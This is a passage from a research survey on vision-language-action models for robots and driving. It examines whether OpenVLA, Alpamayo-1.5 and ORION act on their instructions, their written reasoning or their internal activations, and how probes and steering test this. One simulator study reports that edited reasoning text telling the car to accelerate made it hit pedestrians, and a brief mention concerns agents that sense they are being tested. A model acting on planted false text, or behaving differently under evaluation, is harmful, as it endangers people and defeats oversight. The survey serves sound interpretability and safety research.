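The threshold is set so that 5 per cent of the paraphrases also exceed it, so OpenVLA's 6.8 per cent is barely more than a change of wording would produce. OpenVLA's action responded to 6.1 per cent of 1,000 more complex instructions, which combined several conditions or changed the order of steps, and this is also barely above the rate for paraphrases.

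A strict threshold could miss a small but consistent response, so Jin and colleagues also compared the full range of changes. When a change of target and a paraphrase are picked at random, the change of target moves OpenVLA's action more about 57 per cent of the time for named objects and 58 per cent for positions. Chance would give 50 per cent, so OpenVLA does respond to the target, but only slightly.

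The response rate was only 4.5 per cent in the 44 named-object examples where the directions to the two objects differed by more than 45 degrees. The low rate therefore does not seem to be due to objects so close together that the arm should start moving the same way for both. To check whether the effect appeared later in the movement, the researchers ran 300 pairs of 20-step simulations with a version of OpenVLA trained on the benchmark's tasks. The arm approached the new target in 69.7 per cent of runs when told to pick it up, but in 79.7 per cent when given the original instruction, so the new instruction did not reliably redirect it.

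The paper attributes the 7.7 per cent result to the basic version of OpenVLA in one place and to the version trained on the benchmark's tasks in another. This probably matters little, since the trained version also responded to only 5.7 per cent of changes in named objects.

Octo, another robot model, is a useful comparison because it shows that the test can detect a response. In a further 165 examples from real robots, Octo's action changed with the instruction 66.1 per cent of the time. These recordings lack reliable information about the objects, so they don't show whether the changes were correct.

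An action may change a lot and still be wrong. Octo responded more often than OpenVLA but was not much more accurate. In the tests that gave the target's position, Octo's first movement pointed more towards the new target than the old one in 57.2 per cent of cases, compared with 54.5 per cent for OpenVLA. It pointed more towards the old target in 39.3 per cent of cases, compared with 28.5 per cent for OpenVLA. The remaining movements were ambiguous.

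### Whose picture is it?

The 100.0 and 95.8 per cent figures in SAT-Bench come from Qwen2.5-VL, a different model from OpenVLA with different training. They show that the instruction and image contain enough information to find the target, but not that OpenVLA found it. OpenVLA also made no statement for its actions to contradict. SAT-Bench therefore does not show that OpenVLA understands the target but fails to act on it.

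When the instruction names the object, Qwen2.5-VL can score 100 per cent just by copying the name. The position test is more demanding, but success on it is still evidence about Qwen2.5-VL.

Jin and colleagues questioned OpenVLA itself on 20 examples. It named the original target correctly half the time and the new target only 5 per cent of the time, and its answers never tracked the change. They considered this method unreliable because training had tuned OpenVLA to produce actions, and they did not use the answers as evidence of what it understood. Classifiers trained on OpenVLA's activations could identify the target, which is better evidence that the information reached the network. But Jin and colleagues note that this does not show whether the part that produces actions uses that information.

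SAT-Bench therefore cannot fill in the four-result table for OpenVLA. Treating Qwen2.5-VL's answer as the robot's picture would put most cases under "only the picture changed", even though the picture and the action came from different models. The test also changes the robot's goal but not its surroundings. An agent could have an accurate picture of its surroundings and still fail because it did not take in the instruction.

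### Letting an outside picture decide whether the robot moves

OpenVLA also moved when it should have stayed still. Jin and colleagues gave it blank instructions, requests for missing objects and orders not to touch something. In 92.7 per cent of these cases, its action was within the paraphrase threshold of its action for the original, valid instruction. They call this "blind execution".

Their remedy, VISA, checks OpenVLA's actions before they reach the robot's motors. Qwen2.5-VL first uses the image and instruction to write a short record of the target, whether it exists, which actions the instruction allows or forbids, and whether to proceed. A program then either passes on OpenVLA's action or withholds it. VISA reduced blind execution from 92.7 to 2.8 per cent and still let through 94.0 per cent of valid commands.

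But those invalid instructions followed fixed templates. On 300 invalid instructions with more varied wording, VISA stopped 78.0 per cent. Simply asking Qwen2.5-VL whether the robot should act stopped 87.0 per cent and also let through more of the valid instructions than VISA did (98.2 per cent). Combining the two methods stopped every invalid instruction but let through only 92.2 per cent of valid ones. The structured record is easier to inspect than a yes-or-no answer, but it did not lead to better decisions in this test.

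An extended version generates several possible actions and picks one that points towards the recorded target. In simulation, it reduced the share of runs in which the arm approached the wrong object from 72 to 60 per cent. In a test of lifting an object, the robot succeeded seven times by itself, eight with VISA and nine with a simpler selection method, but ten attempts each are too few to rank the three.

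VISA's record controls whether the robot moves, because the program is written to follow it. Correcting a mistake in the record can block a movement or select a different candidate, but it cannot help OpenVLA plan a better one, because OpenVLA never receives the record.

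## Three tests of the same driving model and why they disagree

In 2026, three research groups replaced Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning and checked whether its planned trajectory changed. Nguyen and colleagues concluded in June that the reasoning strongly influences the driving. Chembu, Rao and colleagues called the reasoning "ornamental" in *CausalDriveBench* in September. In October, Manalu and colleagues described the connection between the reasoning and the trajectory as weak. All three tested the same model, so the disagreement must come from how they tested it and what they counted as a large effect.

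### False sentences in a simulator

Nguyen and colleagues ran their tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. ORION was trained on CARLA data, but Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on data from real roads, so the simulated images were unlike those it was trained on.

The researchers replaced the model's explanation with their own sentence. They then rebuilt the stored values that the trajectory decoder reads, as though the model had written that sentence. When they reinserted the model's original text using the same procedure, the model planned exactly the same trajectory as before, so the procedure itself did not disturb the driving.

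The first test measured single plans on an empty city street with a green light. A false sentence about a pedestrian blocking the lane shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Telling the model to accelerate because the road was clear lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Each sentence changed the planned distance in the same direction on a suburban road.

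The researchers then let the model drive and replaced its text at every step. With the sentence about a stationary car, the vehicle was 2.1 metres behind an unedited run after two seconds, 10.2 metres behind after four seconds and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. With the pedestrian sentence, it was 14.9 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. These distances are much larger than 0.39 metres because the effect accumulates. Each shortened plan slows the vehicle a little, and the next plan starts from that lower speed.

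In the most worrying test, there was an obstacle on the road, but the text was edited to read that the model should accelerate because the road was clear. Without the edit, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in 4 of 4 trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in 3 of 4. The edit had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images only when the obstacle isn't visually prominent. The results differ clearly between the pedestrians and the car, but by only one trial between the two pedestrian positions. Cars and pedestrians also differ in ways other than prominence, so the results don't show where the threshold is or exactly what determines it.

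These sentences changed both the description and the decision, because "Stop for the stationary car in the lane" is a claim about the road as well as an order to stop. The study therefore shows that the text influences the driving, but it doesn't show that the description of the surroundings has this influence.

Alpamayo-R1 responded much less to the same sentences, shortening its planned distance by only 0.04 metres for the pedestrian and 0.07 metres for the car. Nguyen and colleagues call its effects three to five times weaker. By their own averages, the effects are about eight and six times weaker for the two braking sentences, and less than two times weaker for the accelerating one.

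### ORION reacts to words but not to their meaning

The same study gave ORION false descriptions, replacing all three of the answers it writes before planning. The table shows the results on the city street. The middle column gives the average change in the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds:

| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance | Average speed when driving |
|---|---|---|
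| Its own text | 0 m | 6.5 m/s |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane | +0.19 m | 8.2 m/s |
| The traffic light is red | +0.22 m | 8.2 m/s |
| Text ORION had once written before braking | −0.43 m | 5.4 m/s |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m | 5.4 m/s |
| "depicts", 3 times in each answer | +0.23 m | 8.2 m/s |
| "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m | 3.5 m/s |

Telling ORION about a pedestrian in its lane made it drive faster. Giving it the text it had once written before braking slowed it again, even though that text recommended keeping its speed because there were no obstacles. Shuffling the words made no noticeable difference.

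The length of the text seems to matter more than its meaning. Three repetitions of "depicts" sped the car up about as much as the warnings did, and 150 repetitions almost halved its speed. The invented warnings were shorter than ORION's usual answers, which may be why they made the car accelerate.

ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but a reader couldn't predict how from the text's content. Nguyen and colleagues think its text and actions usually agree because both respond to the same images. CARLA is also familiar to ORION, so unfamiliar images can't explain the result.

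### One scene, judged by eye

*CausalDriveBench* mostly tests whether models can identify what matters in a scene. Chembu and colleagues built scene graphs for recorded drives and sorted the visible objects into three types:

- **Active:** removing the object throughout the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. An example is the green light that allows the car to proceed.
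- **Dormant:** the object is not affecting the car, but one realistic action of its own could make it do so within half a second. An example is a pedestrian at the curb who is moving towards the road.
- **Distractor:** the object is visible but is neither active nor dormant, such as a car parked on the shoulder.

Nobody can replay a recorded drive with an object missing, so these labels are judgements. A language model drafted the graphs, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of them. Most corrections changed an object's type, often from a supposed cause to a distractor.

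These types could help researchers decide which edits to a model's stated picture of its situation should change its trajectory. Deleting an active object from the text might change it, but deleting a distractor should not. Chembu and colleagues instead used the types to write questions. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 per cent of the 7,285 questions correctly, below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason2, the type of model Alpamayo-1.5 was built from, scored 70.6 per cent.

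They also described hypothetical changes, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and asked for a new trajectory. In 34 per cent of 1,000 cases, Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory was essentially the same as without the change. But the prompts asked only for a yes-or-no answer and a list of coordinates, with no written reasoning. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces the instruction that the previous Alpamayo model normally receives, which asks for reasoning first and then a trajectory. Some of Alpamayo-1.5's failures may therefore be due to the unusual task. The hypothetical change also came from the question rather than from the model's own account of the scene, so this part of the benchmark does not test whether that account drives the action.

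The claim that the reasoning is ornamental comes from a separate experiment in an appendix, which used a single scene of the car accelerating straight through a green light. Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four models with each of five alternatives: that a pedestrian was approaching, that the light had turned red, or that the car should accelerate, turn left or turn right. They repeated this with the camera images hidden, the car's recent motion hidden, and both hidden.

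Alpamayo-1.5's five trajectories stayed close together every time. The trajectories of OpenREAD, another driving model, spread apart somewhat when the images were hidden and clearly when the recent motion was hidden too. When the researchers removed only the reasoning, Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory still matched the recorded drive.

The researchers report these results in words such as "no effect" and "some effect", with plots but no distances. A real effect could be hard to see on such a plot. In the simulator, for example, the sentence about a stationary car shortened Alpamayo-1.5's two-second plan by 0.39 metres, and a car at 8 metres per second would travel 16 metres in that time.

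A small effect is a less convincing explanation for the trials that hid both the images and the recent motion, because the model then had little except the text to go on, and the text still made no visible difference. The new text may never have reached the stored values that the trajectory decoder reads. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt these values and checked their procedure by reinserting the original text, but Chembu and colleagues describe no such check. OpenREAD's response shows that the replacement worked for that model, but a model with a separate decoder needs its own check.

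A second appendix compares the activations of Alpamayo-1.5 and Cosmos-Reason2 as they process the benchmark's questions. On most types of question, the activations in Alpamayo-1.5's last ten layers varied along only about one to four independent directions, compared with 43 to 58 for Cosmos-Reason2. These layers also hardly changed the model's prediction of the next word. Chembu and colleagues cite this analysis alongside the one-scene experiment, but the analysis did not involve replacing the model's reasoning or examining trajectories.

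Layers that contribute little to the next word may still matter for the car's planned path. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, explain that Alpamayo's decoder reads stored values from every layer of the language model. They estimated how much each part of the network matters for writing the text and for planning the path. In the late layers, the parts that mattered for writing worked mainly on text, while those that mattered for the path also drew on the images and the car's recent motion.

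### Edits on real driving data

Manalu and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models on 349 recorded drives in the format the models were designed for, repeating each test with three random seeds. They also ran AutoVLA on these drives. The table gives the average shift in the trajectory in metres. For the text edits, this is the net effect:

| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
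| Delete the text | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Swap in a decision from another scene | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Negate the decision | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Rewrite the decision with an error | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three edits that changed the meaning. The effects were only 14 to 19 per cent as large as the effect of blanking the cameras, so Manalu and colleagues consider the connection weak. AutoVLA showed the opposite pattern, with deletion and filler affecting it much more than false content did.

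However, the edits changed different shares of the models' text. They replaced Alpamayo's entire sentence but only the part of AutoVLA's longer reasoning that justified the action. AutoVLA still had its original description of the scene, which may have limited the effect of the false content. In ORION's text, the edits changed the justification that followed the recommended action, so the recommendation apparently stayed in place. The finding that a false rewrite did not affect ORION is therefore weaker evidence than the simulator results, where researchers replaced everything ORION had written.

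AutoVLA's response to deletion is also ambiguous. The empty space matches neither its usual reasoning nor the fixed phrase it writes in fast mode, and that mismatch alone could disturb its planning.

### Missing text and false text

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text had almost no net effect, but a false sentence moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. This is probably because the images usually supply the same facts as the model's own text, whereas a false sentence gives the decoder new information, which it partly follows.

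Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, obtained a similar result on rare real situations, such as accidents and road closures. When they hid Alpamayo-1.5's text from the decoder, its planning score improved slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81. When they made the model write nonsense by increasing the randomness of its word choices, its planning got only moderately worse. They conclude that the actions depend only weakly on the reasoning.

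Their measure may miss some of the text's influence. They scored how good each trajectory was but did not report how far it moved when the text changed. If the text improves some plans and spoils others, its average effect on quality could be close to zero even though it changes many trajectories. Nonsense may also affect the decoder less than a clear false statement would.

The studies therefore partly address different questions. The deletion tests show that Alpamayo-1.5 mostly does not need its text to drive well, but the tests with false sentences show that a mistake in the text could change its driving. Nguyen and colleagues reported no deletion test. If they had run one, their verdict might have been closer to the others.

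### Removing the object the text mentions

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. They removed the object that each model gave as its reason, in every camera view where it was visible, and had the model write and plan again. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They used an editing program that also removes shadows and reflections, and excluded scenes where traces of the object remained.

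The new text never mentioned the missing object. This is good evidence that the models' descriptions respond to the images. But the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues checked the cases by hand and do not say how many showed this kind of mismatch.

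### Does a nudge to the right end on the right?

Manalu and colleagues took all the unedited scenes in which a model said it would move left or right and checked whether its trajectory ended on that side. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory matched its text in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. AutoVLA's matched in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset and in 66 of 74 from the dataset used for the Alpamayo models.

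The endpoint is a poor measure of a nudge, though. On a road that bends left, a car may move half a metre right to pass a truck and still finish several metres to the left of its original heading. On a straight road, it may pass the truck and return to the centre of its lane before the 6.4-second plan ends. In both cases, the plan would match the model's stated action but could still fail the test.

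AutoVLA's statements seem to describe larger manoeuvres than Alpamayo-1.5's. On the first dataset, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories ended about 7 metres apart at the median, compared with 0.01 metres for Alpamayo-1.5. A turn of that size is easy to identify from the endpoint. AutoVLA also receives a navigation instruction, which could determine both what it writes and where it goes.

Mayumu and colleagues, using a different rule, found that Alpamayo-R1's trajectory always matched the word "nudge", whereas similar left and right statements from the same model scored 49 per cent in another study. A fairer test would measure the car's position relative to its lane, or compare two plans for the same scene, one made after "nudge left" and one after "nudge right". The example with the missing truck is more convincing than the endpoint scores because both of its paths come from the same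 road, so a bend cannot explain why they are alike.

### How large is the disagreement?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Images | Main change to the text | Amount of evidence | What counted as an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Unfamiliar simulator | False reasons to stop or accelerate | Two empty roads, repeated runs, and 12 trials with obstacles | Distance covered, collisions |
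| Chembu and colleagues | Real | Five false accounts | One scene | Visible separation of the paths |
| Manalu and colleagues | Real, familiar format | Deleted, filler and false text | 349 drives, three seeds | Shift compared with blanking the cameras |
| Wagner and colleagues | Real, rare situations | Hidden or nonsensical text | A test set of rare scenes, three seeds | Quality of the plan |

These studies measure "strong" and "weak" effects on different scales. Nguyen and colleagues report that their braking sentences had an effect of about one standard deviation, meaning the average change was about as large as its usual variation. This measures how consistent an effect is, so a shift of a few centimetres could score the same if it happened every time. Manalu and colleagues divide a sentence's effect by the effect of removing the model's visual input, which would make almost any sentence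 look weak.

A rough calculation puts the two results on the same scale. Suppose a false sentence makes the model plan an extra constant deceleration b. After t seconds, the car is then ½bt² behind its original plan. The 0.39-metre loss after two seconds in the simulator implies that b is about 0.2 metres per second squared. Over the full plan of T = 6.4 seconds, the average shift would be

bT²/6 ≈ 1.3 metres

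and the shift at the end would be about 4 metres. Manalu and colleagues' most effective edit moved the trajectory by 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end. A real plan would not have constant deceleration, but the calculation suggests that the "strong" effect was only about twice the "weak" one.

Two features of the simulator tests could easily explain a twofold difference. Nguyen and colleagues regard their effects as upper limits, because the model probably sees unfamiliar images less well and so relies more on the text. They also tested false hazards on empty roads, where almost nothing in the images contradicted the need to slow down gradually. Manalu and colleagues instead averaged over many kinds of scene and edit. Some of their edits presumably told the car to speed up, which had only about a fifth of the effect of the stationary-car sentence on the city street.

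A false sentence does not obviously have a weaker effect than other changes to the input. Panda and colleagues found that removing a person from the images moved Alpamayo-R1's trajectory by 0.46 metres on average. In another study, rewriting the model's decision to include an error moved the trajectory by 0.48 metres. The two studies gave the model different camera inputs, so the comparison is approximate.

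Another possibility is that Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its speed more than its steering. The simulator tests involved stopping and accelerating on mostly straight roads, while the comparison of endpoints involved only left and right. The shape of the road limits where a car can sensibly go, so the decoder might rely on the images for steering even if it uses the text for speed. None of the studies reports how much the same edit changes speed and steering separately, and the average shifts in Manalu and colleagues' results combine the two.

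The one-scene experiment remains the outlier. Its result with all inputs available could be consistent with the text having a small effect, but its result with the images and recent motion hidden is hard to reconcile with the text having any effect. The experiment should count for much less than the other studies until someone repeats it with measured distances and checks that the text reaches the decoder.

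### Agreement and influence come apart

In two of the studies, the model whose text best matched its actions responded less to the text's meaning than Alpamayo-1.5 did:

| Model and study | How often text and action agreed | Effect of changing the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ORION, Nguyen and colleagues | 74–100% on speed | None in the expected direction |
| AutoVLA, Manalu and colleagues | 89–93% on left or right | 0.01–0.26 m |
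| Alpamayo-1.5, Nguyen and colleagues | 13–100% on speed | Braked or accelerated as the text implied |
| Alpamayo-1.5, Manalu and colleagues | 46% on left or right | 0.48–0.64 m |

*Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of language models, uses this distinction in its scoring. It first checks whether a model's decision follows from an intermediate result the model has stated, then edits that result and checks whether the decision follows from the new version. A model that passes only the first check looks consistent but ignores the edit.

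Alpamayo-1.5's agreement was low even though NVIDIA rewarded this family of models for acting as they said they would. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training raised consistency between reasoning and action by 37 per cent on NVIDIA's own measure. Much of the mismatch in the simulator seems to come from timing. The car began to brake early and was already crawling when it neared the obstacle. Its stated plan was still to slow down, and the researchers counted this as a mismatch because the car's speed was no longer falling.

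The scoring may have added to the problem. It counted any speed change of 10 per cent or less as "maintain". At speeds between 2 and 4 metres per second, all but one of more than 2,000 Alpamayo-1.5 observations fell into that category, regardless of the text. The models also ran with different controllers, so the same threshold may have suited ORION better than Alpamayo-1.5.

A supervisor could use ORION's text to predict what the car would do under normal conditions, but if the supervisor tried to stop the car by writing that a pedestrian was in the lane, the car would speed up. Alpamayo-1.5's text would predict the car's actions less reliably, but correcting the text would be more likely to change them.

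### Acting on the picture means acting on its mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues argue that these models face a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If a model acts on its stated picture, the picture helps explain its behaviour, but any error in the picture can affect steering and braking. If the model ignores the picture's content, those errors don't affect its driving, but the picture explains very little of its behaviour.

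On the suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, although nobody had given it a false hazard. It got stuck and failed to finish in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with the instruction to accelerate on a clear road, it finished every time, so its own mistaken text had apparently kept it from moving.

Such mistakes were fairly common in the unfamiliar simulator. When a pedestrian stood or walked in the car's lane, Alpamayo-1.5's text mentioned something nonexistent in 17 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the distance. ORION's text did so in 50 to 72 per cent. If ORION had acted on the meaning of its text, it would probably have driven much worse.

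ORION's robustness is limited, however. False statements about hazards do not make it brake, but the length of its text can almost halve its speed. An unusual answer can therefore disrupt a model's driving even when the meaning of its text neither affects nor explains its actions.

The size of the trade-off also depends on whether the text or the planner is more often right. Wagner and colleagues extracted each model's stated actions and simulated them with a simple model of a car's motion. Where this changed AutoVLA's score, the stated actions did better than its own trajectory 86 per cent of the time, and its average planning score rose from 3.13 to 3.90. For Alpamayo-1.5, the stated actions did better only 46 per cent of the time, and the score fell from 4.69 to 4.30. Following its text more closely would probably make AutoVLA a better driver in these situations and Alpamayo-1.5 a worse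 one.

A model can also treat different kinds of error differently. The hypothetical Agent C, which brakes if either its images or its text contain a pedestrian, would still brake if its text left out a pedestrian who was in the images, so the most dangerous error would do no harm. Alpamayo-1.5 behaved like this when a stopped car filled its lane, but not when a pedestrian stood near the curb. But Agent C would also stop for an imaginary obstacle in its text, and if the imaginary obstacle were in its vision, a supervisor could not get it moving by correcting the text.

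Nguyen and colleagues suggest either catching false statements before they reach the trajectory decoder or limiting how much the text can affect safety-critical decisions. Catching false statements would preserve the link between text and action, but it requires a checker that can detect the driving model's errors. Limiting the text's influence is simpler, but the text would then explain emergency braking less well, because the car would brake based on the images.

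## Reading and altering the agent's internal representation of its situation

An agent can write "the road is clear" while its activations encode that a pedestrian is in the crosswalk. That unwritten information, rather than the text, may control the braking. OpenVLA writes no text, so any picture it has of its situation must be in its activations. Researchers try to read such a picture with probes, then alter the activations to find out whether the action depends on them.

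### How a probe works

To build a probe for "a pedestrian is in the crosswalk", a researcher would run a driving model on many labelled scenes and save its activations at one layer and one moment. The researcher would then train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, keeping the driving model's weights fixed, and test the classifier on new scenes.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

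p(pedestrian) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights (one per activation), b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability.

If the probe does well on new scenes, the activations contain the fact in a form the probe can extract, but the part of the model that plans the path may not use it. Camera images contain a lot of detail that doesn't matter for driving, and some of it remains in the activations because nothing removed it. The probe may also be working out the fact itself. A powerful enough classifier could learn to find pedestrians in the raw camera pixels, but that wouldn't be evidence about the driving model.

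Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept the same tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe could succeed on this control task only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

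| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the largest one could learn almost any set of tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

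*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still presents control tasks as the standard baseline, but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task. The control task therefore tests only memorization and doesn't resemble language, so comparing scores on the real and control tasks is only a rough guide.

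A control is most useful when it targets a shortcut that might be available to a particular probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activations copied from a chain of thought will help a model answer. Activations from early positions in the text help more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained one set of control probes on random labels that depended only on position. For another set, they shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases.

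### Reading symbolic facts from OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained linear probes on all 33 layers of OpenVLA's language model, counting the initial embedding layer. In each of ten simulated tasks, the robot had to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. At every layer, one probe read facts about objects, such as on(bowl_1, plate_1), and another read facts about the action, such as grasped(bowl_1). The researchers defined 224 object facts and 12 action facts, then dropped those that rarely changed.

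Accuracy was above 90 per cent at most layers for both kinds of fact, and clearly lower at layer 0, where the network has done almost no processing. Lu and colleagues had expected object facts to become readable in earlier layers than action facts, but found no such order.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without a baseline. The filter removed only facts that were true less than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the time. A fact that was true in 4 per cent of frames would have stayed in, and a probe that always output "false" would have scored 96 per cent on it. The tasks were also very similar. The plate was always the destination, and every object except the two black bowls had the same starting position across tasks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity made probing much easier.

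They describe no control task. One based on position would be useful, because the robot probably grasps the bowl at about the same point in every run, so a probe could read "grasped" from how far the arm has travelled.

A bigger gap for testing situation pictures is that all the recorded runs were successful, so they can't distinguish a probe that reads the robot's own picture from one that reads the visible scene. If the gripper closed on empty air and the robot carried on as though it held the bowl, the first probe should output "grasped" and the second should not.

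Lu and colleagues send the decoded facts to DIARC, a symbolic control system for robots that could check them for contradictions. These facts amount to a scene graph, but OpenVLA never receives it, so correcting a fact in DIARC would not change what OpenVLA does next. Jin and colleagues' probes could also identify the target object from OpenVLA's activations, but changing the target barely affected OpenVLA's movements.

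### Comparing the decoded picture with the stated one

When an agent also describes its surroundings, a researcher can compare the description with the probe's output. If the agent writes "clear" but a well-tested probe outputs "pedestrian" and the car brakes, the braking probably came through a bypass. However, once the model has written "pedestrian", its activations encode that word, and the probe may only be detecting the text. Using activations from before the first word of the description avoids this problem.

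Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, compared the answers of Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, with the information in its activations. They asked it about simple diagrams of coloured shapes joined by arrows. It identified an arrow's colour correctly 80.6 per cent of the time, but the arrow's direction only 53.9 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 50. Linear probes could still read the direction from its activations.

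In a pilot, some probes scored almost perfectly by detecting a colour in one patch of the image, without identifying which shape or arrow it belonged to. The researchers fixed this by adding training diagrams in which the target was missing. Their criterion for success is lenient, because any accuracy above chance counts, and for the image they report accuracy at the best of many positions. Stronger evidence is that, for most properties, accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that name the target. Corrupting the activations that carried the signals also affected the model's answers for several properties. The model therefore used some of the information the probes detected, but apparently not enough of it to answer questions about direction.

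Okcu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their grid world, where the stated picture was more accurate than the decoded one. They asked gpt-oss-20b in 15 situations whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, and the model was right every time. Probes on its activations from the original decision were right between 73 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction. Because the answers came from separate runs, the model may not have had all this information when it moved, but it may also have had information that the probes missed.

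### Three ways to change activations

A probe only reads activations, so testing whether the model uses a fact requires changing them. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher could run a driving model on a scene of a crosswalk with a pedestrian, save the activations at one layer, and paste them into a run on the same scene without the pedestrian. If the car now brakes, the copied activations carried something that causes braking.

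An interchange intervention is a more demanding form of patching. The researcher first identifies the part of the activations thought to carry one fact, then predicts what should happen when only that part is replaced with the same part from another run. Suppose a car is turning left on a clear road in one run and going straight towards a pedestrian in another. If the part copied from the second run carries only information about the pedestrian, the car in the first run should wait as if a pedestrian were there but still turn left. If it goes straight, the copied part also carried information about the route.

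Steering needs no second run. The researcher adds a direction v to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the steering. The direction may come from a probe's weights or from the average difference between activations with and without the fact. Researchers have also used steering to reduce signs that a language agent thinks it is being tested.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

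The best-known success of this approach involves the board game Othello, in which each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E6", without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict a legal next move, and only 0.01 per cent of its top predictions were illegal.

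The researchers trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on a network with random weights. The probes therefore depended on something that Othello-GPT had learned.

Li and colleagues then changed one square at a time by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the new colour. They counted an error whenever the model predicted a move that was illegal on the edited board or missed one that was legal. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that could never arise in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised what to do on those boards, so this is strong evidence that its moves depended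 on the decoded board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had done badly. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player who moves next, rather than black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Adding one of the probes' directions to the activations changed the moves as reliably as the earlier edits had, with 0.10 errors on average. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board.

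Othello-GPT outputs only moves, so it has no stated picture that could differ from the decoded one. The game also has fixed rules, so the researchers could work out exactly which moves should follow from each edit. A driving model's response to a hidden pedestrian is much harder to predict precisely.

### Steering a robot towards a mug

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (September 2026), Jeong, Choi and colleagues applied probes and steering to OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that plans eight small movements at a time. The simulated robot had to put two mugs on two plates. They argue that probes for robots should read what a movement will do as well as where things are now.

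The robot tried 32 candidate movements from each of 404 situations. A probe that received only the activations predicted the white mug's later height fairly well (R² = 0.64, where 1 is perfect). When the probe could also combine the activations with the candidate movement, R² rose to 0.95. The activations therefore contained enough information for a simple probe to predict how the same movement's effects would differ between situations.

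They then tried to steer the robot, using 20 situations for each of seven quantities. The table shows the typical effect for two of these, measured as the difference between strong steering in each direction. A positive number means that the quantity changed as intended:

| Direction added to the activations | Height of the gripper | Closeness of the white mug to its plate |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that reads the current value | −4.2 mm | −11.3 mm |
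| Random direction | +0.6 mm | −1.8 mm |
| Direction calculated through the action head | +9.8 mm | +11.9 mm |

Steering along the direction that best predicted a quantity often changed that quantity the wrong way. Jeong and colleagues found a successful direction by combining the probe with the model's action head, the part that turns its last activations into movements. They calculated which change in the activations would make the head produce a movement with the desired effect. This worked in 138 of 140 situations. Over 2.4 seconds, steering could bring the gripper to 9 centimetres from the white mug or leave it 20 centimetres away, compared with 11.8 without steering.

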